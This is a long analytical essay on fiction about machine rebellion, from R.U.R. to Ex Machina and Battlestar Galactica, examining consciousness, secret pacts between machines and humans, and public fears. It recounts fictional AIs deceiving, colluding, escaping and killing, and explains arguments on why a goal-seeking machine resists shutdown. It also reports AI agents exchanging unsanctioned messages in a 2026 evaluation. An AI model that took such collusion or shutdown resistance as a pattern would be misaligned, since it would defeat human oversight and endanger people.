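# Conscious machines, secret pacts and extermination wars in science fiction about AI rebellion, and what they show about public fears

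## The story of the rebelling machine and its origins

Machine rebellion is a plot in which artificial beings stop obeying and act against the people who made or own them. Familiar examples are HAL 9000, the ship's computer that murders its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and Skynet, the defence network that sets out to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films (from 1984). A few elements recur in these stories: a machine that becomes conscious, a secret pact between machines or between a machine and some humans, a war in which one side tries to exterminate the other, and containment, which is any means of limiting what a machine can do, from a built-in rule to an off switch. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Cambridge, call rebellion the most potent fear about AI in *The automaton chronicles* (2018).

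A machine needs only agency to rebel, but storytellers tend to make it conscious and sentient as well. Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by planning and acting. A warehouse robot that works out a new route around a blocked aisle has a little agency, though hardly anyone supposes that it is conscious. Consciousness is subjective experience, which a machine would have if it actually saw red rather than merely sorting red parts from green ones. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so a machine that felt pain when a needle went into its hand would be sentient. Anything sentient is conscious, but a conscious machine might not mind what happened to it. In *Life, but not as we know it*, a study of AI in popular culture, Luke Goode (2018) finds that *2001*, *Terminator* and *The Matrix* all feature a machine intelligence that gains consciousness and self-awareness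 and then rebels.

### Before the robots

Artificial servants first appeared in literature nearly three thousand years ago, and in the oldest stories they do their jobs. Homer's god Hephaestus has golden handmaidens who help at the forge, and the bronze giant Talos throws boulders at ships that approach Crete. Cave and Dihal read most of these classical machines as expressions of hope for a servant who always obeys or a soldier who never tires. Suspicion came later, in tales where machines are destroyed although they have done nothing wrong. Medieval rumour credited scholars such as Roger Bacon with a bronze head that could answer any question, and the tales end with the head in pieces. In a probably apocryphal story about the philosopher René Descartes, sailors find his clockwork copy of his dead daughter and throw it overboard.

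In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature, not a machine, out of dead tissue and runs from it in disgust. Other people drive it away too, and it kills Victor's young brother. It then promises that if Victor makes it a female companion, the pair will go to the wilds of South America and trouble nobody. Victor agrees, but well into the work he realizes that the two might reproduce without his help. He fears that "a race of devils" might spread over the earth and endanger the human species, a wider threat than one angry creature. He tears the unfinished female apart, and the creature takes revenge on the people he loves.

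Samuel Butler applied that worry to real machines. In "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, he treated engines and watches as a new kingdom of life that evolves fast because people keep choosing the better designs. Humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, well looked after but not in charge. He called, perhaps jokingly, for immediate war to the death on every machine. In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country has followed this advice and destroyed nearly three centuries' worth of inventions. One of its scholars had argued that although present machines had little consciousness, later ones might have more. Butler's machines never disobey anyone, and humans attack them because of what they might become. In *The Wreck of a World* (1889), a novel published under the name W. Grove, machines gain the power to reproduce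 and do turn on people.

### *R.U.R.*, step by step

The Czech playwright Karel Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* in 1920. It opened in Prague early the next year and reached New York in 1922, according to the online introduction *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. Grove's novel is some thirty years older, so Goode cannot be quite right to call *R.U.R.* the first science fiction story of a machine uprising. But Čapek's play was the one that became known abroad, and it spread the word "robot". The literary journal Blackbird's *R.U.R. Introduction* (2022) credits the word to Čapek's brother Josef. He took it from *robota*, which means serfdom or drudgery, according to Robot 100's *R.U.R. and the Vision of Artificial Life*.

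Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* is worth reading closely because it contains every part of the later plots and the usual summary (robots become conscious and revolt) oversimplifies it. The two English texts differ in places. Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair made the stage version (Čapek, 1923, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*), and David Wyllie's translation (Čapek, 1921, *R.U.R.*) is fuller.

These robots are made of flesh. A factory on a remote island mixes their tissue in troughs, a thousand to a batch, and spins their nerves and veins in a mill. Young Rossum, the engineer who designed them, left out whatever doesn't help with weaving or counting, such as feeling happy, playing the piano and liking to go for a walk. The result is a very intelligent worker with no wants, which costs a hundred and fifty dollars fully dressed. Harry Domin, the general manager, demonstrates this to Helena Glory,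 a visitor from a league that wants to liberate the robots. He orders a robot to take his typist, a robot called Sulla, to the dissecting room and have her cut open. Helena is horrified, but Sulla is willing to go. She explains that she would "cease to move", and she cannot tell whether she fears death. Now and then, however, a robot throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this Robot's Cramp and send the robot to the stamping mill, while Helena thinks it is the soul.

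The robots then gain feeling in two stages. When Helena arrives, Dr. Gall, the head of the physiological department, is already working on pain nerves, because robots that feel no pain break their fingers in the machinery. Later Helena, by then Domin's wife, asks Gall to give the robots souls, because she believes that they could not hate people if they were a little more human. He can offer only what the play calls a physiological correlate, an adjustment to their "irritability", which he secretly makes in a few hundred robots over three years.

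One of these is Radius, who works in the library, smashes statues and announces that he wants to be master over people. In the stage version, Gall sticks a needle into his hand and describes the stamping mill to him. Radius flinches at the needle and trembles at the description, and Gall hears his heart flutter. These tests look for sentience, in the form of pain and dread, and address consciousness only by implication. In Wyllie's version, Gall is more guarded. He checks Radius's eyes and his response to the needle, and when Helena asks whether Radius has a soul, he says he doesn't know.

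Čapek gives three explanations for the robots' revolt and lets them all stand. Gall is sure that the robots' new feeling caused it. He says the altered robots have stopped being machines and know that they are superior. Busman, the business manager, points out that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones, and blames the number of robots, which customers demanded and the company supplied. The third explanation is that people armed the robots, first when workers in America rose against them and smashed them, and again when governments bought them as soldiers. Before any rebellion, robot troops had killed more than seven hundred thousand civilians on a human commander's orders. The likeliest way to fit these explanations together is that the few altered robots lead the many armed ones. Radius commands the attack on the island, and in Wyllie's translation Gall's best robot,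 Damon, who is not in the stage version, goes to a firm in Le Havre, where the first robot union then appears.

The managers on the island have had no news for a week, and when the mail boat arrives exactly on time, they assume the robots' revolt is over and toast the boat's punctuality. Domin is already planning the next containment measure, a factory in every country making "National Robots" of different colours and languages, so that robots will hate one another for ages to come. But the boat carries only leaflets, with orders for robots everywhere to kill all mankind, preserve the factories and railways, and go back to work.

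Now the managers try to bargain. Nobody can make a robot without old Rossum's manuscript, and robots wear out within about twenty years. Busman proposes trading the manuscript for safe passage, then shelling the factory from the ship once everyone is aboard. Domin rejects the double-cross because he thinks humanity should keep its word. He polls the other men, and all vote to sell except the builder Alquist, who leaves the decision to God. He does not ask Helena, who burned the manuscript that morning after learning that women had stopped bearing children because the world no longer needed people. So the trade that summaries of the play often mention never takes place, and the robots never hear of it. Busman runs out to offer them half a billion in cash instead and dies on the electric fence.

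The robots kill everyone on the island except Alquist, whom Radius spares because he works with his hands. A year later, their expeditions have searched the world and found no other human alive. Asked why the robots killed them, Radius answers that "slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings", and recommends reading history. Humanity was already dying out because births had fallen. The robots are dying too, eight million in that year, and they are sterile. Radius offers Alquist the whole earth for the formula. Busman had hoped to trade the same formula to the robots, and both deals fail because it has been burned.

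Čapek returns to the dissecting room at the end of the play. Alquist threatens to dissect a young robot called Helena, whom Gall had modelled on the human Helena, and her companion Primus says he will kill Alquist first. Each robot then volunteers to go in the other's place, whereas Sulla, in the opening, would have gone in without objecting. Alquist lets the pair go and murmurs "Adam—Eve", though nothing in the scene establishes that they can have children.

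Many writers borrowed only the revolt. Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories around 1940, complained that the magazines of his youth kept repeating one plot, in which a man makes a robot and the robot destroys him. He used the term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear behind it, that an artificial being will turn on its maker, and he built safeguards into his own fictional robots partly to get away from it. Goode describes Asimov's stories as largely optimistic and meant to reassure. Critics now apply his term to later films.

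### Four hopes, each with its fear

Rebellion is one of several things people fear from intelligent machines. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorts their hopes and fears into four pairs.

| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
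| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: humans become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: AI offers power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

Stories of machine rebellion pair the hope of dominance with the fear of uprising. In *R.U.R.*, governments buy robots for their armies to gain power over other countries, and the robots they trained to shoot end up fighting against humans. The play also pairs ease with obsolescence. Domin promises that everything will be practically free and nobody will have to work, and ten years later the newspapers report a week without a single birth.

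On this account, control connects each hope to its fear. In the hope for ease, a machine that does all the work frees people as long as they decide what it does and who gets the proceeds. Once they lose that control, the same machine doing the same work makes them superfluous. The hope for dominance leads to its fear even more directly, because a weapon strong enough to beat any enemy is also strong enough to beat its owner.

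Cave and Dihal give another reason to expect that people will lose control of their machines. In *The automaton chronicles*, they write that people want machines that are "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". Dihal argues in the summary of a Cambridge lecture that the qualities machines would need to fulfil human hopes would also let them choose not to.

That argument is too hasty as a claim about machines. Čapek's unaltered robots keep accounts, speak several languages and fight wars for years without refusing anything, apart from occasional cases of Robot's Cramp. In the play that made the plot famous, then, robots can be competent without the will to refuse, which they gain only through a separate intervention. The argument is much stronger as a claim about imagination, because people picture a highly capable servant as a person, and a person can refuse. Cave and Dihal acknowledge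 that these perceptions may be quite detached from the technology, but argue that they can still influence how people develop and regulate it. Their scheme classifies works and doesn't measure how many people hold each fear. That requires surveys, including a later one that asked the public about the eight hopes and fears.

### Expressing a fear, creating it, wording it

*From Homer to HAL*, a University of Cambridge article about a research programme on AI narratives, includes a question about how stories "affect, reflect and perhaps even infect" thinking about AI. The phrase combines claims that need quite different evidence.

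One claim is that the stories express fears people already have, and *R.U.R.* fits this well. Čapek wrote it just after a mechanized world war and amid fierce labour conflict, when many people around him who never mentioned robots were angry at machines. *Go to Hell, Robots!*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a hugely successful German anthology from the same year that collected 275 poems, many of them raging against the machine age. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, similarly holds that hopes and fears about intelligent machines have changed as the machines have, from automata to machine learning. The weakness of such evidence is that a critic can find something in the mood of almost any decade to match almost any story.

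The claim that stories create fear is a stronger one, and matching dates cannot support it. To show that stories made people more afraid than they would otherwise have been, researchers have to compare viewers with similar people who did not watch, or measure the same people before and after. Confident statements about this influence are more common than measurements of it. In the University of Cambridge article, the researcher Beth Singler says that the people who write AI narratives, and the people they write for, directly influence AI research, but the article gives no test of this. Butler developed a full-blown fear of machine supremacy from reading Darwin, before there was any tradition of robot films. The fear can evidently start without the stories, though they may still add to it.

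A more modest possibility is that stories supply the words people use to talk about AI. "Robot" comes from Čapek, and Dihal has pointed out with some alarm that a US Navy report referred to Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Goode thinks the public needs evocative stories like these to approach a technical subject. But borrowed words are poor evidence of belief. Goode also observes that some journalists use "Skynet" to convey a serious threat, while others use it to mock people who fall for science fiction hype. A count of how often the name appears in print therefore measures how well known the films are, but not how many of the people using it are afraid.

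## How stories make a machine conscious

Nobody can observe another being's experience directly, so writers who want an audience to believe that a machine has a mind show behaviour that people already treat as a sign of experience in each other. Some writers specify when the machine awakens, down to the minute in Skynet's case, but a small gesture can also convey the awakening. The television series *Westworld* (HBO, from 2016) is set in a theme park full of humanlike robots, which the staff call hosts. Near the end of the first episode, the park's head of security questions a host named Dolores, who says that she has never lied and would never hurt a living thing, but she later slaps and kills a fly that lands on her neck.

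Stories often make a machine seem conscious by making it fear death. HAL pleads with the astronaut who is disconnecting him, and in *Blade Runner* (1982) the artificial man Roy Batty seeks out his designer and asks for more life. Čapek had already used the device in reverse by making Sulla willing to go to the dissecting room. But a machine that avoids destruction may not be afraid of anything. In "The Quality of Life", a 1992 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, a repair tool called an exocomp appears to disable its own controls rather than go into danger. The android officer Data concludes that it is alive, after asking the ship's doctor what life is. The *Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch* of that episode (2012) recounts that her textbook answer covers fire and crystals but leaves out Data.

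Other writers use love and grief. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (Walton, 2024) describes Fiona Moore's story "The Little Friend" (2022), in which medical AIs go wrong until people give them space to mourn their dead patients. Lying, which Ava does so well in *Ex Machina*, also makes a machine seem conscious, because a liar needs some idea of what another person believes. In Asimov's "Liar!" (1941), a telepathic robot falsely tells the robot psychologist Susan Calvin that the colleague she loves returns her feelings, because its rules forbid it to harm her and the truth would hurt. Understanding heartbreak doesn't prove that a robot has feelings, though a reader may well suppose it does. The novelist Peter Watts, in *Notes and References*, his commentary on *Blindsight* (2006), points out that a creature can track the intentions of others without being aware of itself.

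Writers can also build these doubts into the plot by having a character demand proof that the machine has a mind. Dr. Gall does this briefly with his needle in *R.U.R.*, and Philip K. Dick based a whole novel on such a test.

### The empathy test

In Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), a nuclear war has killed most animals, and most healthy people have left for colonies on other planets, where androids work as their servants. These androids are organic, and nobody can tell them from humans by looking. Some kill their owners and flee to Earth. Rick Deckard, a bounty hunter for the San Francisco police, earns a thousand dollars for each fugitive he kills (officially, "retires"). Before each killing, he has to make sure his target isn't human.

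In Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Rick Deckard uses the Voigt-Kampff test to tell androids from humans. He attaches a sensor to the subject's cheek to detect blushing and shines a narrow beam into one eye to detect tiny muscle movements. He then describes a series of situations, many involving harm to animals, such as being given a calfskin wallet. Humans in Dick's world react with immediate, involuntary shock, while androids can only imitate it a fraction too late. Rachael Rosen, who passes for the niece of an android manufacturer, gives herself away when Deckard remarks that his briefcase is genuine human baby hide and the needles move only after a delay.

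The test measures a quick feeling for the suffering of others, not consciousness or sentience. A creature could be in agony and still care nothing about a calf, so failing the test ought not to settle whether it is wrong to kill an android, even if the test works perfectly. It may also misidentify humans. Psychiatrists in the novel suspect that some human patients with flattened emotions would fail, and a bounty hunter who tested one of them would end up killing a person.

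In Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, androids that fail the empathy test are not always killed. Rachael fails and goes home because she is the legal property of the company. Deckard, a bounty hunter, may kill only androids that have run away from their owners, so the test shows who is an android, but whether he may kill them depends on property law. Another bounty hunter, Phil Resch, shoots a captured android, the opera singer Luba Luft, with so little feeling that Deckard takes him for an android. Resch passes the test and is free to carry on. John Isidore, whom radioactive dust has left mentally impaired, shows more empathy than almost anyone in the book but still counts as a second-class citizen.

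Dick does give readers some reason to trust the test. In one scene the android Pris snips the legs off a spider to see how many it needs for walking, while Isidore looks on in misery. Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* leaves out this scene and most of the other support. The film calls its androids replicants and never shows anyone passing the test, now spelled Voight-Kampff. The replicant Leon shoots his examiner partway through. Rachael fails after more than a hundred questions, instead of the usual twenty or thirty. She has believed that she was human because her maker gave her another person's memories. Later she asks Deckard whether he has ever taken the test and gets no answer.

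In *Blade Runner*, the police captain explains that the designers expected replicants to develop emotions of their own after a few years, and limited them to a four-year life as a precaution. If so, a replicant might fail the empathy test only because it is young. Roy Batty, after hunting Deckard across the rooftops, saves him from a fatal fall moments before his own four years run out. Deckard had come to kill him on the assumption that a replicant could not care about anyone. Dick's novel leaves it uncertain whether retiring an android is murder, but the film's rescue scene makes it hard to deny that it is.

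### Is Data property?

"The Measure of a Man", a 1989 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, takes a similar dispute to court. Bruce Maddox, a roboticist, wants to take apart Data, an officer on the starship Enterprise, to learn how to build more like him. Data refuses because, as Alan Shapiro recounts in an essay on the episode, he thinks the procedure is too risky and expects that even a successful copy of his memories would keep the facts but lose "the flavor of the moment". DeCandido (2011) reports in *Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch* that Data also argues from consistency. The engineer La Forge sees better with his artificial visor than other people do with their eyes, yet Starfleet, the service they all belong to, doesn't make every officer swap. Starfleet can't claim Data's brain just because it would be useful if it can't claim a human officer's eyes for the same reason.

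Data resigns, and Maddox replies that property cannot resign. Phillipa Louvois, the legal officer at the local starbase, finds a twenty-first-century precedent in Maddox's favour and rules that Data belongs to Starfleet. She sums up the ruling as "Data is a toaster," according to TrekCore's *Episode Quotes*. Captain Picard challenges the ruling and forces a hearing. Louvois has no staff, so Picard has to defend Data, and his first officer Riker, Data's friend, has to argue that Data is a thing. Louvois warns that if Riker does less than his best, she will rule for Maddox immediately, according to TrekCore.

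Riker argues that a man built Data's body and wrote his software to serve human needs. He has Data bend a steel rod, detaches his forearm, and then switches him off in front of the court. The demonstration is devastating to watch, but the reasoning is poor. Picard agrees that Data is a machine, but replies that humans are machines of another type and that parents don't own the children they make. The off switch also proves little, since an anaesthetist can make a human unconscious in much the same way.

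Picard then asks Maddox to define sentience, and Maddox names intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. The episode uses "sentience" to mean all three, not just the capacity to feel good or bad. Maddox has to concede that Data is intelligent. To show self-awareness, Picard asks Data what is at stake in the hearing, and Data lists his rights, his status and perhaps his life. Nobody can demonstrate consciousness, so Picard asks what would follow if Data had even the smallest degree of it.

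The answer matters because Maddox hopes to build many more androids like Data, and a ruling that Data is property would settle the status of a whole race before it exists. During a recess, the ship's bartender, Guinan, reminds Picard that societies have always found disposable creatures to do their dirty work, and Picard realizes that they are talking about slavery. Shapiro compares the case to that of Dred Scott, an enslaved man who sued for his freedom and lost when the US Supreme Court declared that Black people could never be citizens.

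Louvois's final ruling is narrower than Picard's speech. She says that she has no idea whether Data has a soul, or whether she has one, and rules that he is free to choose and so to look for the answer himself. She doesn't find that he is conscious. In effect, she rules that when nobody can tell whether a being is conscious, its supposed owner may not settle the matter by dismantling it.

A court can apply such a rule without a theory of consciousness, but Louvois never says how much doubt is enough. Data earns the benefit of the doubt partly by talking well and partly by having packed his medals and a hologram of a dead lover when he thought he was leaving the ship. An exocomp can do neither. The episode also argues the case for treating Data as property less fully than the case against it. DeCandido notes that Riker never cross-examines Maddox or makes a closing argument. And the ruling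 settles less than it seems to, because Picard and Data have to defend android rights again when Data builds a daughter.

### Remembered pain in *Westworld*

The android hosts in *Westworld* live through short scripted days, called loops, for the entertainment of paying guests, who may rape or kill them. Afterwards, technicians repair the hosts' bodies and put their memories out of reach without destroying them. Robert Ford, one of the park's two founders, then installs an update called the reveries, which lets hosts draw on those memories for more lifelike gestures.

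The host Maeve, who runs the saloon's brothel, starts having flashes of another life. She draws a figure she has glimpsed in a protective suit. When she goes to hide the drawing under the floorboards, she finds a stack of identical drawings that she can't remember making. She also remembers a bullet wound in her belly, though her skin has no scar, so she has an outlaw cut her open, and the bullet is there. She stops believing in the life the park has written for her, which can't explain the bullet. She soon pressures two technicians into raising her intelligence and recruits other hosts to fight their way out.

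Maeve could discover the loops through memory alone, since a bullet in the wrong place would be just as good a clue to someone who had never suffered. Memory also gives her a self that is larger than her current role, because she can compare that role with earlier ones. Pain gives her a reason to act. She keeps returning to the murder of a daughter she had in a previous role, and hosts relive such scenes in full rather than recalling them faintly. Dolores takes a similar route. She comes to recognize the voice guiding her as her own, and shoots Ford in front of his guests.

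In the first season's finale, Ford says that suffering led the hosts to awaken, an insight he credits to his dead partner, Arnold. Taken literally, this is close to circular. A host can only suffer if it already feels, so suffering can't be what first makes it conscious. The story makes more sense if the hosts are sentient from early on and remembered pain adds self-awareness. Čapek's robots follow the same order, gaining pain first and "souls" later.

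Maeve's revolt is weaker evidence of a free mind than it seems. Bernard, a host who works as a programmer, shows her that someone has written her escape into her code, including the part where she recruits the others. She refuses to believe him and boards the train out of the park, but then gets off to look for her daughter. The most natural reading is that going back is her first decision outside the script, in which case she may have been following her code during the violent uprising.

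### Intelligence without experience

Watts's *Blindsight* separates intelligence from consciousness. The title refers to a real condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their field of view, yet can point to objects there better than chance. In the novel, the spaceship Theseus meets an alien vessel, Rorschach, at the edge of the solar system, and Rorschach chats with the crew in fluent English. The ship's linguist concludes that it doesn't understand a word. It has learned from human broadcasts which replies go with which remarks. The idea goes back to the philosopher John Searle's 1980 Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces sensible Chinese answers by following a rulebook.

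The crew then capture two scramblers, their name for the creatures inside the vessel. Scramblers solve difficult problems but, as far as anyone can tell, have no conscious experience. They are also hostile, because human broadcasts resemble a virus to them. The broadcasts are full of people talking about themselves and their feelings, which an intelligence with no self must spend effort decoding and cannot use. The scramblers' side responds as it would to an attack, without hatred or ambition. The scramblers are aliens, not machines, but Watts also gives the crew's ship an AI. Late in the book, the narrator learns that it has been issuing orders through the body of the ship's commander, because people are happier to take orders from something with a face.

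Watts calls the relation between sentience and intelligence the heart of the book, using "sentience" roughly for self-awareness. In his notes he argues that the conscious mind mostly approves decisions that unconscious processes have already made, then takes credit for them. He adds that self-awareness is slow and uses a lot of energy, and that pleasure can be a fatal distraction, citing laboratory rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres until they starved. He also welcomes a 2006 experiment in which unconscious thought seemed to produce better complex decisions than conscious thought.

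The case is weaker than the novel makes it seem. Other psychologists have had trouble repeating the 2006 result. More importantly, the unconscious processes that Watts admires all take place in creatures that are also conscious, so they don't show that a whole mind could function at a human level without experience. Watts acknowledges the objection that natural selection would have eliminated consciousness if it were a waste. He adds that dodos could have reasoned the same way about themselves, but he thinks the objectors are probably right and describes the book as a thought experiment.

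Classics of Science Fiction's *BLINDSIGHT by Peter Watts* (2026) finds Watts's premise of intelligence without consciousness much easier to accept now that billions of people talk to chatbots that have no self-awareness. "At least we hope they don't," the reviewer adds. The hedge is needed because chatbots support the premise only if we already know they aren't conscious. The novel itself shows only that readers can follow a story about brilliant creatures with no inner life and that nothing in the story is contradictory, so signs of intelligence aren't automatically signs of experience.

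### Motive, claim and guilt

Consciousness is common in these plots partly because it gives the machine a motive that audiences understand without explanation, such as Roy Batty's wish to live longer. The broadcaster KQED observes that Jules Verne and H. G. Wells invented many strange devices without considering that the devices might want to act on their own. A machine without wants, such as a submarine, remains part of the setting.

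Consciousness also gives the machine a moral claim on people, whether or not it rebels. Data has one of the strongest such claims in science fiction, and when he is threatened with being dismantled, he resigns. World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) argues that switching machines off would become far more serious if they were conscious. An audience that accepts this can want a dangerous machine stopped and still be uneasy about how people stop it.

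If the machine has a claim, whoever ignored it is guilty, and the story becomes one about the makers. Adafruit's *Melinda Snodgrass The Measure of a Man #StarTrek @StarTrek* (2016) reproduces the speech in which Picard tells the court that its decision will "reveal the kind of a people we are". The episode's writer, Melinda Snodgrass, has called it a Picard script more than a Data script, and in *Snodgrass Measures "Measure of a Man" On Blu-ray* she describes it as a way to discuss the nature of humanity. Guilt makes the fear of a rebellion partly a fear of deserving it. By the time Dolores shoots Ford, viewers have watched guests brutalize her for ten episodes, and many will think that the park deserved it.

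Walton raises a serious objection to this sympathy. If people near you died in massacres every day, Walton suggests, you would find it grotesque for a popular kind of story to try to make you feel for the weapons. Walton thinks that much fiction about AI comes close to this, because it dwells on the inner lives of machines and leaves out the people whom real AI systems harm. The objection does not apply to "The Measure of a Man", where a powerful institution threatens a machine that is no danger to anyone. It does apply to *Blade Runner*, where the police captain mentions in a single sentence that the replicants slaughtered twenty-three people on their way to Earth, and the film never returns to the victims.

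### Danger without awakening

Only some stories require a machine to become conscious before it can be dangerous, though consciousness and the motive to rebel often arrive together. The war in the *Terminator* films begins when Skynet becomes self-aware, and the hosts in HBO's *Westworld* cannot turn on the guests until they remember. *Blade Runner* mostly fits this pattern, because its replicants return to Earth because they want to live. In *R.U.R.*, Gall blames the revolt on the robots' new feelings, while Busman blames it on their numbers. In *2001*, the astronaut Dave Bowman tells a television interviewer that no one can truthfully say whether HAL has real feelings, and the murders make sense whether or not it does.

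Other stories have no awakening. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new computer games accidentally connects to the computer that controls America's nuclear missiles and invites it to play "Global Thermonuclear War". The problem, as KQED puts it, is that no one told the computer they were just playing. It tries to win, partly by searching for the real launch codes, and when the boy asks whether this is a game or real, it asks what the difference is. The boy gets it to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner, and it then works out that nuclear war is one of them, without anyone appealing to its feelings.

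Michael Crichton's film *Westworld* (1973), from which HBO took its premise, shows that a story's robots can be dangerous without an inner life. It has the same kind of park, with robots that guests may shoot. Faults spread from robot to robot like an infection, and the chief technician admits that computers designed some of the machines and that nobody knows exactly how they work. A robot gunslinger then kills one guest and hunts another through the park. Nothing in the film suggests that he remembers or resents anything. The television series added the inner life forty years later.

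A conflict of goals requires only agency. If a machine chooses plans according to how likely each one is to achieve its goal, it will rate plans in which someone interferes with it below plans in which no one does. Being switched off is a kind of interference, so the machine has a reason to prevent it unless its designers have made it accept being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't do so if it is switched off. This reasoning doesn't assume that the machine feels fear or experiences anything else, but it does assume that the machine has the power to act on its plan. A chess program plans against its opponent but harms no one, because it can only move pieces.

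A machine without feelings can be dangerous even if it only pursues goals that people give it, as the computer in *WarGames* did. Perhaps Watts is wrong, and any machine clever enough to be a serious threat would have to be conscious. Even then, the damage would come from its planning rather than from its experience.

Walton goes further and argues that many harms from AI, such as biased automated decisions and the loss of privacy, don't resemble an uprising. A system can contribute to either without planning against anyone. People who watch only for signs of consciousness will miss those harms, as well as the danger of a machine that feels nothing but pursues the wrong goal very competently.

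## Secret pacts between machines and with humans

A machine that plans well may still need help, for instance from someone who can open a locked door. In many stories it gets that help through a secret pact, a hidden agreement that goes against the interests or orders of others. The terms may be simple wages, as when the AI Wintermute hires burglars in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984). In *R.U.R.* the managers planned to trade the robot formula for their lives, but the offer never reached the robots. In most later stories the two sides make a deal, and one of them usually breaks it.

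### Colossus and Guardian

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American president gives control of his nuclear missiles to a computer sealed inside the Rocky Mountains because he believes a machine without emotions will keep the peace better than he can. Joseph Sargent filmed the book as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). Colossus soon announces that there is another system, and the Soviet government then admits it has built Guardian, a computer with the same job. Each machine asks to be connected to the other, and both governments agree. In the film, the American president hopes to find out what the Soviet machine can do.

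The machines begin with elementary multiplication, which amuses the people watching, but soon move beyond known mathematics. In *Evil AI @ The Movies*, a tongue-in-cheek series, the AI researcher David Pynadath (2007) says they build a mathematical interlingua, a shared language between two systems of quite different design. Everybody knows the machines are talking, so only the content of their pact is secret. In the novel the exchange is too fast for anyone to monitor, and in the film nobody can interpret it.

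When the two governments cut the line, the machines demand that it be restored. Then Colossus launches a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian launches one at Texas, each targeting the country it was built to attack. The governments give in. In the film, they do so too late to save a Siberian town, and the Soviets tell the press that a meteorite hit it.

Missiles let the machines enforce the pact against humans, but neither the novel nor the film explains why two machines built by enemies should trust each other. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, in If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, suggests a possible reason. It starts with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each decide whether to inform on the other. If both stay silent, each serves two years, and if both inform, each serves three. If only one informs, the informer serves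 one year and the other serves four. Each prisoner does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and serve three years instead of two.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the supplement's writers work, then wrote programs that could read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Colossus and Guardian would have the same advantage if each could inspect the other's workings, but Forbin, the designer of Colossus, could not join in because he can't read either machine. The supplement also describes how two machines might jointly build a third that both trust. Jones's machines do something similar. They merge, which leaves no second party to break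 the agreement, and order the construction of a still larger computer, on the Isle of Wight in the novel and on Crete in the film.

The humans also make a secret pact. Forbin persuades Colossus that he needs nights alone with his colleague Cleo Markham, who pretends to be his mistress and carries messages to the others. Pynadath recounts how Colossus asks Forbin how many times a week he requires a woman. Forbin answers "every night", and Colossus replies that it asked about "require", not "want". The conspirators start to disarm the missiles during maintenance, but Colossus has noticed and detonates warheads to punish them. Jones returned to the idea in *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), where rebels receive radio instructions from Mars for disabling the machine. The Martians then arrive to collect half of Earth's oxygen.

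The story may express a fear of communication that people can't read. A short online essay, also titled *Colossus*, connects the film with anxiety about networked "electronic brains" and notes that it appeared months after the first link on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. But the novel had the same plot three years before that link, and Jones may have been thinking more of secret diplomacy between the superpowers than of computer networks. People now have a more literal reason for the fear, because AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation exchanged unsanctioned messages in July 2026.

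### Ava and her tester

In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), a programmer called Caleb spends a week at the remote estate of his employer, Nathan, to judge whether Nathan's robot Ava has a mind. Cameras record Caleb's sessions with Ava, but power cuts keep interrupting the recording. During one of them, Ava warns Caleb not to trust anything Nathan says. She later tells him that she causes the cuts by overloading the supply when she recharges.

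Ava therefore makes the secrecy possible and gives Caleb what he takes for love. In return, he can only offer to help her escape. Once Caleb learns that Nathan intends to wipe her memory and build the next model, he gets Nathan drunk, takes his keycard and reprograms the security system so that a power cut will open the doors instead of sealing them.

Nathan has been listening through a battery-powered camera. He tells Caleb that the real test was whether Ava could use him to escape, and he is pleased with the result until he learns that Caleb changed the locks the night before. Ava walks out of her room and whispers something to Kyoko, Nathan's silent robot servant. The two robots stab Nathan to death. The audience never hears the whisper, so the film contains a second pact, between two machines, and only they know its terms. Ava then leaves Caleb locked in the house and takes the helicopter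 that has come for him.

In *Ex Machina*, Caleb's only leverage over Ava is his control of a lock, and he loses it when he reprograms the lock. After that, Ava has no practical reason to keep her side of the pact. She also has a reason to leave him behind, because he would be the only person outside who knew she was a machine, and she would have to trust him for the rest of her life. The film doesn't show her weighing this. She would gain by leaving him whether or not she had ever liked him, so the ending can't settle whether any of her affection was real.

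### Baltar, who knew, and Baltar, who didn't

The two versions of *Battlestar Galactica* tell of the same betrayal with very different traitors. In the 1978 series, the Cylons are robots built by a reptilian species, so they are not rebelling against human makers. Baltar convinces the president of humanity's twelve colonies that the Cylons want to end a thousand-year war, but the peace talks are a trap, and the Cylons wipe out the colonies. Baltar had bargained for his own colony to survive under his rule. When he complains that one side can't change a bargain, the Cylon leader answers that there is no other side and that it would be foolish to trust a man who sold his own race. The Cylons execute him in the cinema version, but on television they spare him so that he can hunt the survivors.

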